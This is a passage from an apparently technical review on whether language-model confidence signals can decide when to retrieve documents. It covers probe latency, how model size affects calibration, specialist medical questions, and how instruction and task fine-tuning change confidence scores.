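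For Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, where never retrieving was the best simple policy, the gate gained 1.0 point by retrieving for only 14% of questions. The 3.5-point gain on Natural Questions is less certain because the main measure accepts any answer that contains the reference, and Qwen3-32B writes longer answers when it has passages to read. The gain was 0.6 points with exact match and 0.4 with F1.

### Choosing how much to read

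Gates were much worse at deciding between one passage and five. Dong and colleagues examined the questions where the four extra passages changed whether the answer was right. Low closed-book confidence separated the corrected answers from the newly wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.44 to 0.58. Gates that could choose among zero, one and five passages did not significantly outperform the best two-option gate in any of the seven settings. These results are plausible, because closed-book confidence can't show whether the answer is in the first passage or the fourth.

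Dong and colleagues found that combining signals did not help. They fitted a logistic regression to the answer's log-probability, token entropy, the margin between the top two tokens and question length. Its AUROC for choosing between one passage and five ranged from 0.41 to 0.60 and averaged 0.49, which is no better than chance.

For the first passage, where confidence is useful, the combination did worse than a single score. Its AUROC averaged 0.68 over the seven settings, compared with 0.69 for the log-probability and 0.71 for token entropy. It beat entropy in only one setting, by 0.01. Three of its four inputs come from the same closed-book answer and probably overlap heavily, so the regression had little new information to offset the errors in its fitted weights. Because the test combined similar scores, it doesn't show whether agreement between samples would have added more.

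The similarity scores that the search engine gives the retrieved passages were sometimes a better signal than the log-probability. On Wikipedia, they predicted the effect of the first passage with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.76, compared with 0.68 to 0.74 for the log-probability. With the pools for Natural Questions and MS MARCO, they also predicted the effect of reading more passages, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.61. The scores are available only after a search, but a search for one passage takes about 18 milliseconds. A system could search first and use the scores to decide whether to show the passages to the model, although Dong and colleagues did not test this.

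### The cost of the probe call

The probe call is slow because it has to write an answer. Qwen3-8B needs about 27 milliseconds for each token it writes, and reading a passage adds much less. The gate runs the probe for every question and saves the time for retrieving and answering with passages only on questions it skips. To be faster than always retrieving, it needs

share of questions skipped > probe time / time to retrieve and answer

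With Qwen3-8B's times for TriviaQA and Wikipedia, that share is 81% of questions for one passage (107/132 ms) and 53% for five (107/201 ms). With pools and a cap of two passages, the gates skipped far fewer questions, 19% on TriviaQA and none on the other two sets. A simple policy could give every question a passage in the same time, so the gains from rationing with pools turned into losses. At a cap of half a passage on TriviaQA, a 7.5-point lead became a 6.1-point deficit.

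The gate stayed ahead in three of the four Wikipedia settings because it skipped 60% to 86% of the questions there. For most questions, the probe then replaced the answer with passages instead of adding passages to it.

A faster signal would change this calculation. Suppose the gate could decide after the first token of the closed-book answer, which takes about 27 milliseconds, and finish the answer only when it skips retrieval. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, it would have to skip about 52% of questions to be faster than always reading one passage, and about 22% to be faster than always reading five. Gabriel and Wang's results suggest that first-token confidence ranks short answers well enough for this. The timings come from a system that handled one question at a time, and the probe could take less time per question on a server that processes many at once.

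Ten samples from Qwen3-8B take about a second if they run one after another, five times as long as an answer with five passages. Even if they run in parallel, they use ten times the computation of one answer. Adding agreement between samples to a gate is therefore worthwhile only if it improves accuracy a lot, or if retrieval is very slow or expensive.

### How the baseline changes the verdict

The three studies agree better when they use the same baselines. In all of them, retrieval guided by confidence does better than random retrieval at the same rate. The entropy gate that Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested beat random selection by 2.4 points on Natural Questions and 2.0 on TriviaQA. In the Gemini replay by Sah and colleagues, the lead was about 0.016 F1, and the gates that Dong and colleagues tested gained up to 7.5 points when retrieval was scarce.

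The gains are smaller when compared with the better of the two fixed policies on each question set. The entropy gate leads by an average of 0.4 points across the six sets. For the commercial models, choosing the better fixed policy in each of the 18 combinations raises the baseline from 0.467 to 0.470 and cuts the gate's lead to 0.013, some of which does not come from selection. Neither study tested the fixed depth of two or three passages that beat the gates in Dong and colleagues' experiments with pools.

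It matters as much whether efficiency is measured in searches or in model calls. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe their gates as more efficient than constant retrieval, and the gates do run fewer searches. But they make more model calls. Constant retrieval takes one call per question, while the entropy gate takes between 1.2 and 2.0. DRAGIN and SeaKR take more calls than the gates do. The gates make most sense where searches are limited or expensive, or where retrieved documents correct many answers but also spoil many others. If retrieval does more harm than good overall, as on the medical questions that She and colleagues tested, a gate also has to perform better than never retrieving.

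A developer can measure rescues, harms and latency on a sample of questions, but a small sample may not be enough to choose a policy. Dong and colleagues simulated pilot tests with 400 labeled questions, and in each one selected the fastest policy whose accuracy was within one point of the best fixed policy's. With pools for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, 98% of the pilots led to the same choice as the full data, which was to read five passages every time.

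For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, where a gate helped most, only 17% of the pilots agreed with the full data. In 56% of the pilots, the chosen policy was more than one point less accurate than the best fixed policy on the remaining questions. A stricter rule that required statistical evidence that a policy was accurate enough reduced that share to 10%.

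## Confidence in larger models and on harder questions

Developers usually tune a gate on one model and a few question sets. When they move to a larger model, they might expect its confidence to be at least as useful, since a more capable model could also be better at judging its own answers. Much of the early support for this expectation came from one study.

### The expectation in 2022

Kadavath and colleagues compared four base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The models had the same design and training, so the comparison isolated the effect of size better than many later ones.

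Larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions in almost all cases. Answers to which a model assigned a P(True) above 50% were more accurate than its average answer, and this difference grew with model size. Detectors trained to predict P(IK) on trivia also ranked arithmetic, code and story questions better when built on larger models.

The good calibration depended on the question format. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made even the largest model's calibration much worse. A larger model's answers are also harder to judge. Models of every size could tell right answers from wrong ones more easily when a small model had written them, probably because small models make more obvious mistakes.

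### Size within one family

Newer studies of single model families partly confirm the trend. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. The larger models had lower ECE and higher AUROC with both token probabilities and verbalized confidence. But the gains leveled off, and the 8-billion-parameter model was competitive with larger ones. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were often close to chance.

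A third score used a separate model to rate hedging words such as "probably". The AUROC trend partly reversed with this score. The smallest models often did not follow the instructions, and the rating model rated such replies as uncertain. Many of those replies were also wrong, so the score measured failures to follow instructions as well as doubt.

Calibration can also improve with size for a reason unrelated to self-knowledge. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked eleven models from three families to answer questions from TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a school science test, and to give a confidence from 0 to 100 for each answer. The table shows the results for the Qwen2.5 family.

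| Parameters | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |

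The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests. If a model states 0.95 for every answer, its ECE is the gap between 0.95 and its accuracy. If its accuracy then rises from 34% to 92%, its ECE falls from 0.61 to 0.03, while its AUROC stays at 0.5. Shen concludes that calibration improved because accuracy rose toward a nearly fixed confidence level. The improvement shrinks when questions get harder, which is why the largest model's ECE is more than five times as high on TruthfulQA as on ARC.

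Ranking improved in the larger Qwen2.5 models, but the best AUROC was only 0.655. In the Llama family, AUROC barely changed on ARC, from 0.531 with 1 billion parameters to 0.538 with 8 billion. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters answered 89% of the ARC questions correctly but had an AUROC of 0.509.

Stated confidence may be an especially poor indicator of model size. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) asked models to rate themselves in several ways, and their ratings of effort, ability and understanding varied more with model size than their ratings of confidence did. On hard tasks, all of these ratings were less closely related to size.

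*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) examines whether a model can tell when to keep its answer after other models disagree, which depends on knowing whether the answer was right. For each model, Hu used the best of several signals, including token probabilities. In the Qwen2.5 family, the AUROC was near chance with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.78 with 7 billion. It stayed at about that level in larger models, and the 72-billion-parameter model scored 0.81 on ARC and 0.67 on TruthfulQA. Each test had 200 questions, so small differences mean little. The results for the smallest model also conflict, since another experiment in the paper gives it 0.72 and 0.73.

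Other within-family results are mixed:

- *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how well confidence scores hold up when the wording changes. It found a mild improvement with size, but the trend varied between scores and models.
- *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) found no steady relationship between size and calibration. On one task, smaller models had lower ECE but worse Brier scores. The direction of the calibration error also reversed between tasks.
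- *GENUINE* (2025), a method that combines uncertainty at several levels, reports better ranking and calibration with larger models, including Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) studied continuations of text instead of answers to questions, measuring whether a model's uncertainty about its own text matches how well it predicts human text. Across four model families, the error changed fairly predictably with model size, but it improved more slowly on data with more rare patterns. The paper's theory predicts that a tenfold increase in size multiplies the error by about 0.47 for code and 0.79 for stories. Confidence about rare facts might improve slowly for the same reason, although the study did not test this.

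### Separating size from training

Comparing models from different families cannot isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in training. In *SELFDOUBT* (2026), the AUROC of the paper's own score rose from 0.775 for Qwen3-4B to 0.841 for GPT-OSS-120B, two models from different companies. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters checked its own answers more reliably than one with 1.5 billion. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters was less reliable than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, despite its similar size.

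ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested verbalized confidence in 15 commercial models on 200 multiple-choice questions. In every family, the larger model of a generation had the lower Brier score. The widest gap was between Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367. A model that always guesses and states 25% confidence would score 0.1875. But Flash-Lite also did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models, so a newer release can be a step backward.

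The Brier score also falls when a model becomes more accurate, so a lower score may come from better answers rather than better self-knowledge. Scores also varied with the amount of reasoning, not only with model size. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with little reasoning and 0.117 with the standard amount. Tao and colleagues similarly found that Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode matched or beat the much larger GPT-4.1 on uncertainty estimation.

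The choice of scoring method can matter more than the choice of model. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models that also accept images, AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.74 across scoring methods, while model family, size and generation had little effect on it. Stronger models could answer more questions at a given error rate, largely because they made fewer errors overall.

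It is also unclear whether larger models are better at assessing their own knowledge or only at judging how difficult a question is. Kadavath and colleagues found that two similarly capable models predicted their own knowledge somewhat better than each other's. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and found no systematic advantage for a model predicting its own correctness. A general estimate of difficulty is still useful for a gate, but it can miss what a particular model has or has not learned.

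### Internal Confidence in three models

Chen and colleagues tested Internal Confidence on Phi (3.8 billion parameters), Llama (8 billion) and Qwen (14 billion). The models come from different families, and Phi's prompt included two examples while the others had none, so the comparison does not isolate size. The first three question sets are from the main experiment. The last three are harder and include SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

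| Question set | AUROC, 3.8B | AUROC, 8B | AUROC, 14B | ECE, 3.8B | ECE, 8B | ECE, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.647 | 0.687 | 0.719 | 0.079 | 0.254 | 0.265 |
| SciQ | 0.607 | 0.581 | 0.626 | 0.104 | 0.167 | 0.182 |
| GSM8K | 0.539 | 0.657 | 0.668 | 0.199 | 0.031 | 0.057 |
| SimpleQA | 0.612 | 0.556 | 0.560 | 0.182 | 0.674 | 0.103 |
| MuSiQue | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.576 | 0.093 | 0.744 | 0.054 |
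| TruthfulQA | 0.564 | 0.632 | 0.580 | 0.407 | 0.154 | 0.005 |

On the first three sets, ranking improved with model size but calibration worsened. Average AUROC rose from 0.598 for the smallest model to 0.642 and then 0.671 for the 14-billion-parameter model, while average ECE rose from 0.127 to 0.151 and 0.168. A developer who looked at only one of these measures would therefore choose a different model depending on which it was.

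Both rankings changed on the harder sets. The two smaller models had an average AUROC of 0.610 and the largest had 0.572, yet the largest was by far the best calibrated. On TruthfulQA, it had an ECE of 0.005 and an AUROC of only 0.580, so its average confidence was about right but its scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Llama had an ECE of 0.744 on MuSiQue, probably because it claimed it could answer most of the questions, although it can answer few of them.

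### Specialist medical questions

She and colleagues examined how harder questions affect a retrieval gate. They gave Qwen2.5-32B 500 questions from each of three medical tests. MedQA has four-option questions from the US medical licensing exam, the health and biology part of MMLU-Pro has questions with three to ten options, and MedXpertQA has ten-option questions for specialists. The system retrieved five documents per question from a collection of 10,000. The AUROC measures how well the margin between the two most likely options predicts whether the closed-book answer is right.

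| Measure | MedQA | MMLU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.781 | 0.891 | 0.506 |
| Closed-book accuracy | 72.2% | 80.8% | 14.8% |
| Accuracy with retrieval | 74.6% | 79.4% | 26.0% |
| Change in points | +2.4 | −1.4 | +11.2 |
| Rescues | 23 | 11 | 66 |
| Harms | 17 | 13 | 13 |

Confidence ranked answers well on the two tests where retrieval made little difference, but no better than chance where retrieval helped most. She et al. call this a paradox.

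They then compared five signals on 200 of the specialist questions:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Highest option probability | 0.394 |
| Margin | 0.391 |
| Entropy | 0.390 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.522 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.391 |

The first three signals come from the same probabilities, so they are nearly one signal. Agreement and verbalized confidence are more distinct, but neither worked. The model often gave the same wrong answer in every sample, so agreement missed many of its errors.

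Correcting the scores did not help either. Stretching them while keeping their order left the AUROC at 0.506, because AUROC depends only on order. Reversing the order gave 0.494. Weighting each score by how closely the question resembled those in MedQA gave 0.503, and combining the approaches gave 0.507. With every version, the most accurate threshold was the one that retrieved for all questions.

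She and her colleagues repeated the confidence test on five much larger models, using 200 questions from each benchmark. The interface for these models didn't provide token probabilities, so they used verbalized confidence. Each table cell gives closed-book accuracy, then AUROC.

| Model | Parameters | MedQA | MMLU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 229 billion | 87.0%, 0.815 | 88.0%, 0.674 | 31.0%, 0.532 |
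| Qwen3.7-Plus | 397 billion | 94.5%, 0.869 | 93.5%, 0.649 | 57.5%, 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 744 billion | 95.0%, 0.842 | 93.0%, 0.627 | 45.0%, 0.538 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 1 trillion | 91.0%, 0.461 | 92.0%, 0.529 | 30.5%, 0.493 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 96.0%, 0.542 | 90.0%, 0.485 | 41.0%, 0.408 |

On the specialist questions, only Qwen3.7-Plus had an AUROC clearly above chance. The largest model had the lowest AUROC, although it was more accurate than two smaller models.

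### How far the medical result reaches

Some of the failure in Qwen2.5-32B may come from lucky guesses. Random guessing among ten options is right 10% of the time, and the model was right 14.8% of the time. If the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses at random otherwise, then k + (1 − k) × 0.1 = 0.148, so k is about 0.05 and nearly two thirds of its right answers are lucky guesses. A score that perfectly detected knowledge still could not separate lucky guesses from wrong ones, so its AUROC would be 0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68.

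Guessing explains much less of the shortfall in the larger models. By the same calculation, a perfect knowledge score could reach about 0.92 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.96 for Qwen3.7-Plus, but their actual scores were 0.408 and 0.614.

The samples are also small. Qwen2.5-32B answered only 74 of the 500 specialist questions correctly, so the standard error is about 0.04 and the true AUROC could be as high as 0.57. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got only eight of its 200 MedQA questions wrong, which makes its AUROC there very uncertain. The paper gives three AUROCs for the same margin signal on MedXpertQA: 0.506, 0.391 and 0.45. The 0.391 comes from the smaller sample, but the paper does not explain the 0.45. The evidence that the signal was weak is stronger than the evidence that it pointed in the wrong direction.

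A gate could also add little accuracy on any of these tests. By the headroom formula, a perfect gate could beat the better fixed policy on MedXpertQA by only 2.6 points, because retrieval harmed 13 of 500 answers. The limit is 3.4 points on MedQA and 2.2 on MMLU-Pro. These figures are approximate because the counts of rescues and harms do not exactly match the reported changes in accuracy. The main risk on specialist questions is therefore that a gate skips useful searches. In the test of five signals, the gates reached 17.5% to 19.0% accuracy, while always retrieving reached 27.0%.

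The document collection came from MedQA's training material, and a larger or better matched collection might have changed how much retrieval helped on each test. The results for the five large models do not include accuracy with retrieval, so they show weak confidence but not that retrieval would have helped.

Those models also come from five companies, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of size alone. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain their weak confidence signals. The large models answered 88% to 93.5% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, but their AUROC there was at most 0.674. Kimi-K2.6's confidence ranked its answers no better on MedQA than on the specialist test. Some of the weakness may therefore come from verbalized confidence itself.

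### Signals that are wrong together

On the specialist questions, none of the five signals was clearly better than chance, so none could correct the others' errors. If two signals each have an AUROC of 0.39 and their correlation within each group is 0.5, the formula used earlier gives their sum an AUROC of 0.37. The sum is slightly worse than either signal alone because both tend to rank the questions in the wrong order.

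A rule fitted to the smaller sample could raise the AUROC from 0.39 to 0.61 by reversing the signs, but the full set of 500 questions does not support that reversal. The margin's AUROC there was 0.506, so reversing it gains nothing.

Hu found that combining signals did not help in two small Qwen2.5 models either. A logistic regression on verbalized confidence, token probability and entropy had an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.78 for the best single signal. This is weak evidence against combining signals in general, because the test had only 120 questions per case and choosing the best single signal after seeing the results favors it.

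She and colleagues recommend signals that do not depend on the model's self-assessment, such as a classifier that identifies specialist subjects or an estimate of how well the collection covers the question. A subject classifier could send every specialist question to retrieval without ranking them. Confidence might also help send specialist questions to retrieval if it is generally lower on them. The AUROCs above would not show this, because they measure ranking only within each test.

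### Why thresholds do not carry over

A threshold can fail on a larger model even if both models rank their answers equally well. The chance that an answer with a given score is right depends on the model's overall accuracy:

odds of being right at score s = overall odds of being right × (frequency of s among right answers / frequency of s among wrong answers)

Suppose a smaller model answers 54% of questions correctly and a larger one 68%, and their confidence scores have the same distribution for right answers and the same distribution for wrong ones. Their AUROCs are identical, but at a score where the smaller model is right 57% of the time, the larger model is right 71% of the time. If retrieval is worthwhile only when the chance of a correct answer is below 57%, the larger model needs a lower score threshold.

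With normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.75, the best threshold for the smaller model triggers retrieval on 53% of its questions. The same threshold triggers retrieval on 48% of the larger model's questions, but the best share for that model is 27%. If retrieval corrects 32% of wrong answers and makes 24% of right ones wrong, the extra searches reduce the number of right answers by about 0.8 per 100 questions. Keeping the larger model's retrieval share at 53% would be slightly worse.

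The rates of rescue and harm may also change with model size. Dong and colleagues found that they differed slightly between 8- and 32-billion-parameter models.

On harder questions, the same confidence score means a lower chance of being right, so a threshold chosen on easier questions accepts too many wrong answers. Shen chose thresholds on ARC meant to keep errors among accepted answers to 20%, then applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Recalibrating each model's scores for each test reduced Gemma 3 12B's excess from 12.6 points to 0.9. Llama 8B stayed about 30 points over because its scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

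## Calibration before and after fine-tuning

Models of the same size can differ in how developers trained them, and training affects confidence scores as well as answers. Four training states matter here:

- A base model has learned only to predict text.
- An instruction-tuned model has also learned to follow requests. Developers usually combine supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it learns to write answers that earn a high reward.
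- A task-tuned model has had supervised fine-tuning on one kind of work, such as translation.
- A reasoning model has learned, mainly through reinforcement learning, to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers.

Fine-tuning can change a model's confidence without changing its accuracy. Suppose that on each of 100 questions, a base model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. The first answer is right on 60 questions and the second on the other 40, so the model is calibrated. More training to predict text would not change these probabilities, because they already minimize the average penalty for assigning the right text a low probability.

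Now suppose a developer rewards right answers. Sampling from both answers earns the reward 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while always giving the first earns it 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the first answer's probability toward 1. That answer is still right 60% of the time, but the model's self-consistency has risen from 0.6 to almost 1.

### Why base models can be calibrated over meanings

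Pretraining scores individual tokens and never adds up the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why the total probability of a meaning can still match the model's accuracy. They sample several answers to each question, use a second language model to reduce each answer to a short standard form, and take the share of answers with the most common form as the model's confidence.

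Their argument starts from a model that is not calibrated. Suppose it gives its main answer a total probability of 0.7 on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering the total for every wording of that answer to 0.6, and raising the rest to 0.4, would reduce the average training loss:

reduction = 0.6 × log(0.6 / 0.7) + 0.4 × log(0.4 / 0.3) ≈ 0.023

Training should already have found such a simple improvement, so a well-trained base model shouldn't have this error.

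The improvement is simple only if the model can easily predict its own answer before writing it. A model writes one token at a time, so to make every wording of "Paris" less likely, it has to adjust its probabilities from the first token. This requires an early estimate of how likely it is to end up answering Paris, but not of whether Paris is right. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect a model to be calibrated if it has learned only to predict text and can easily make this estimate.

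They prove that calibration is equivalent to having no improvements of this kind left. Theory only partly supports the claim that training removes these improvements, so experiments are needed to test it. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets, asking for a single word, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning. Only base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated.

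Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning broke the calibration, as the example of the 100 questions would suggest. Step-by-step reasoning broke it even in base models. A model that needs to work out 17 × 24 can't predict how often it will arrive at 408, so the second condition fails.

A gate can treat agreement between samples as a probability only in a narrow set of cases, which excludes most deployed models. Agreement can still rank answers, as it did in Gabriel and Wang's tests of instruction-tuned models.

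### Self-assessment after instruction tuning

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares base and instruction-tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options. The researchers tested the tuned models once with the base models' plain prompt and once with the chat format, to separate the effect of training from that of the format. The table gives the ECE averaged over the six models.

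| Signal | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each option | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Verbalized confidence, percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
| Verbalized confidence, phrase | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

Average accuracy rose from 68.1% for the base models to 72.9% for the tuned models in the chat format, but every signal became less well calibrated. Training caused most of the change. For P(True), the chat format lowered the ECE of three of the six tuned models.

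The averages hide large differences between models. The ECE of P(True) rose from 0.027 to 0.113 for Llama 3.1 70B, but from 0.021 to 0.655 for Gemma 3 4B.

These figures cover all four options, of which three are always wrong. A model that assigned 85% confidence to every option would have an ECE of 0.60, however often its chosen answer was right. A gate uses only the confidence in the chosen answer, so its calibration error could be much smaller. The figures are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size in a retrieval system.

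The paper cites two explanations from earlier research. Reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are right. Optimizing for human preferences can also shift probability away from alternative answers, an effect called preference collapse.

Models rate an answer lower when it is presented as the user's, which undoes part of the damage to calibration. This presentation lowered the average ECE by 0.098 for P(True), 0.179 for percentages and 0.261 for phrases. ECE fell in all 18 combinations of model and signal, and 15 of the differences were statistically significant. Subtracting the average reduction for P(True) from the last column of the table leaves about 0.19, still twice the base models' figure.

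Fine-tuning seems to improve the calibration of verbalized confidence mostly by lowering inflated values. Average confidence fell by 0.181 for percentages and 0.268 for phrases, almost exactly as much as ECE did. This helps a retrieval rule that compares confidence with a fixed probability, but not necessarily one with a tuned threshold.

### Mixed results on short labels

Instruction tuning does not always worsen calibration. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 open models with up to 9 billion parameters on sorting requests by purpose, such as labelling "Set an alarm for 7am" as a request to set an alarm. They measured calibration on 500 requests to voice assistants, with 60 possible labels, and used the probability of the exact text the model wrote as its confidence. The table shows the eight pairs of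 base and instruction-tuned models.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 23.4% | 34.2% | 0.074 | 0.124 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.6% | 58.0% | 0.098 | 0.207 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 62.2% | 65.0% | 0.220 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.4% | 62.4% | 0.173 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8% | 29.6% | 0.157 | 0.179 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.4% | 43.8% | 0.380 | 0.448 |
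| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.8% | 64.2% | 0.396 | 0.329 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 65.0% | 62.2% | 0.171 | 0.249 |

ECE rose in five pairs and fell in three, and the average barely moved, from 0.209 to 0.211. Accuracy was no guide to calibration. The tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were less accurate than the base versions but better calibrated, while the two smallest Qwen models became more accurate and worse calibrated. (The paper also gives a lower accuracy for the tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model, 46.9%.)

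Llama 3.1 8B also appears in the MMLU study, where tuning made its calibration worse. The results may differ because the studies define confidence differently. The base version was right 68.8% of the time here, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.312 of its ECE. Its ECE was 0.396, which means some of its confidence scores were too low.

One would expect low scores from the probability of a single exact text, because a base model might write the same label in several ways or add other words to it, which splits the probability. Tuning teaches a model to reply with only the label, which could bring the probability of the text closer to the model's accuracy. Ganesh and colleagues did not add up the probabilities of different wordings of the same label, so the base models' poor results don't contradict the argument about meanings.

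A model that is almost always wrong can also have a low ECE. Pythia 1.4B had the lowest ECE of all 41 models, 0.032, but it answered only 3% of the requests correctly and assigned very low probabilities to its answers.

### Fine-tuning on one task

Fine-tuning a model on a single task changes it less than instruction tuning does, but developers may do it often. In *Confident in a Confidence Score*, Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and Cheung (2026) fine-tuned six models on English-to-Afrikaans translation, SQuAD questions and GSM8K mathematics problems. The models were the small, older BART and Flan-T5, Llama 3.1 8B, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Qwen2.5 14B.

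Flores and colleagues calculated twelve confidence scores for each model and task. Six use probabilities, three compare repeated outputs, and three are versions of CoCoA, which multiplies a token-based uncertainty score by the disagreement between outputs. They used PRR to evaluate all 216 combinations of three tasks, six models and twelve scores. Their results are therefore about ranking, although they use the term "calibration".

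They report that fine-tuning made 112 combinations worse, 43 of them significantly, and 104 better, 47 of them significantly. They conclude that the direction of the change can't be predicted from the original model. The even split is probably misleading. Token probability rises with confidence and token entropy falls, so their PRR values have opposite signs. Fine-tuning BART for translation changed PRR by +0.209 for token probability and by −0.208 for token entropy. Both scores became better at ranking translations, but the published count appears to include the second change as a deterioration.

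With the signs aligned, the results look much more consistent. For BART, Flan-T5 and Llama, 71 of the 72 comparisons on translation and SQuAD improved. Gemma 2 9B was an exception on translation, where its probability scores and disagreement measures all got worse.

On mathematics, results got worse after fine-tuning in all 36 comparisons for BART, Flan-T5 and Llama, but the starting values are doubtful. For the untuned Gemma 2 9B and Qwen models, the paper lists a PRR of exactly 0.500 or −0.500 for every score, with no variation between runs. These look like default values, perhaps because the untuned models got every problem wrong under the strict grading. If the other models started from the same default, their apparent decline is not evidence that fine-tuning damaged a working score.

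### Whether a combined score gave protection

An untuned model often continues the text instead of doing the task, so Flores and colleagues also compared the model after its first epoch (one pass through the training examples) with the final model. They count 110 of 216 combinations as worse, only two of them significantly, but the same problem with signs probably affects this count. The table shows some of the changes in PRR, with signs aligned so that positive numbers mean better ranking. Disagreement measures how much the outputs differ in wording, and the CoCoA version shown is based on token entropy.

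| Model and task | Token entropy | Disagreement | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, translation | +0.132 | +0.108 | +0.139 |
| BART, SQuAD | +0.011 | +0.031 | +0.021 |
| Flan-T5, translation | +0.159 | +0.209 | +0.143 |
| Flan-T5, SQuAD | +0.139 | +0.063 | +0.268 |
| Llama, translation | +0.101 | +0.020 | +0.072 |
| Llama, SQuAD | −0.116 | −0.161 | −0.160 |

CoCoA improved when the other two scores improved and declined when they declined. On SQuAD, training Llama beyond the first epoch worsened all twelve scores, by between 0.096 and 0.334. A combination would have been most useful here, but when both scores in a product have become worse at ranking, neither can compensate for the other. The three training runs varied a lot, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

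For BART, Flan-T5 and Llama, fine-tuning changed the calibration of all three versions of CoCoA in the same direction as that of token entropy on every task.

Flores and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on part of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and measured how well each score identified right answers to the rest. They report that AUROC fell in 35 of 72 cases. CoCoA got worse for three of the six models, whether it is read as a confidence score or an uncertainty score. For Qwen, the AUROC of token probability fell from 0.687 to 0.553, and that of one version of CoCoA, read as an uncertainty score, fell from 0.666 to 0.515. These figures are rough because TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, and the researchers removed some and split the rest.

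A different combination might still be more reliable after fine-tuning. CoCoA has no fitted weights, and both of its factors come from the model being fine-tuned. A signal from outside the model, such as how well the document collection covers the question, would at least not change with the model's training.

### How the amount of training matters

The ranking can also change during a single training run. When Flores and colleagues trained models for ten epochs, PRR shifted by up to 0.290 between consecutive epochs. For Qwen on translation, the ratio between the probabilities of the best candidate and a lower-ranked one worked well at first, but the summed probability of the top candidates worked better later.

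The number of training examples mattered less often. When the researchers used 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 examples and the same number of epochs, PRR differed significantly in 31 of the 216 combinations. More examples also mean more training steps, and when the researchers held the number of steps constant, PRR differed significantly in 13 combinations.

Developers often stop training when accuracy on a validation set stops improving, without considering confidence. Two versions of a model with similar accuracy may differ greatly in how well their confidence scores predict errors. A developer who plans to use a retrieval gate can save several versions during training and compare them on this before choosing one.

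### Confidence that changes when the answer does not

To see how scores become misleading, Flores and colleagues followed individual test examples from the first epoch to the final model. They call a change relatively overconfident if confidence rose while quality fell, and relatively underconfident if the reverse happened.

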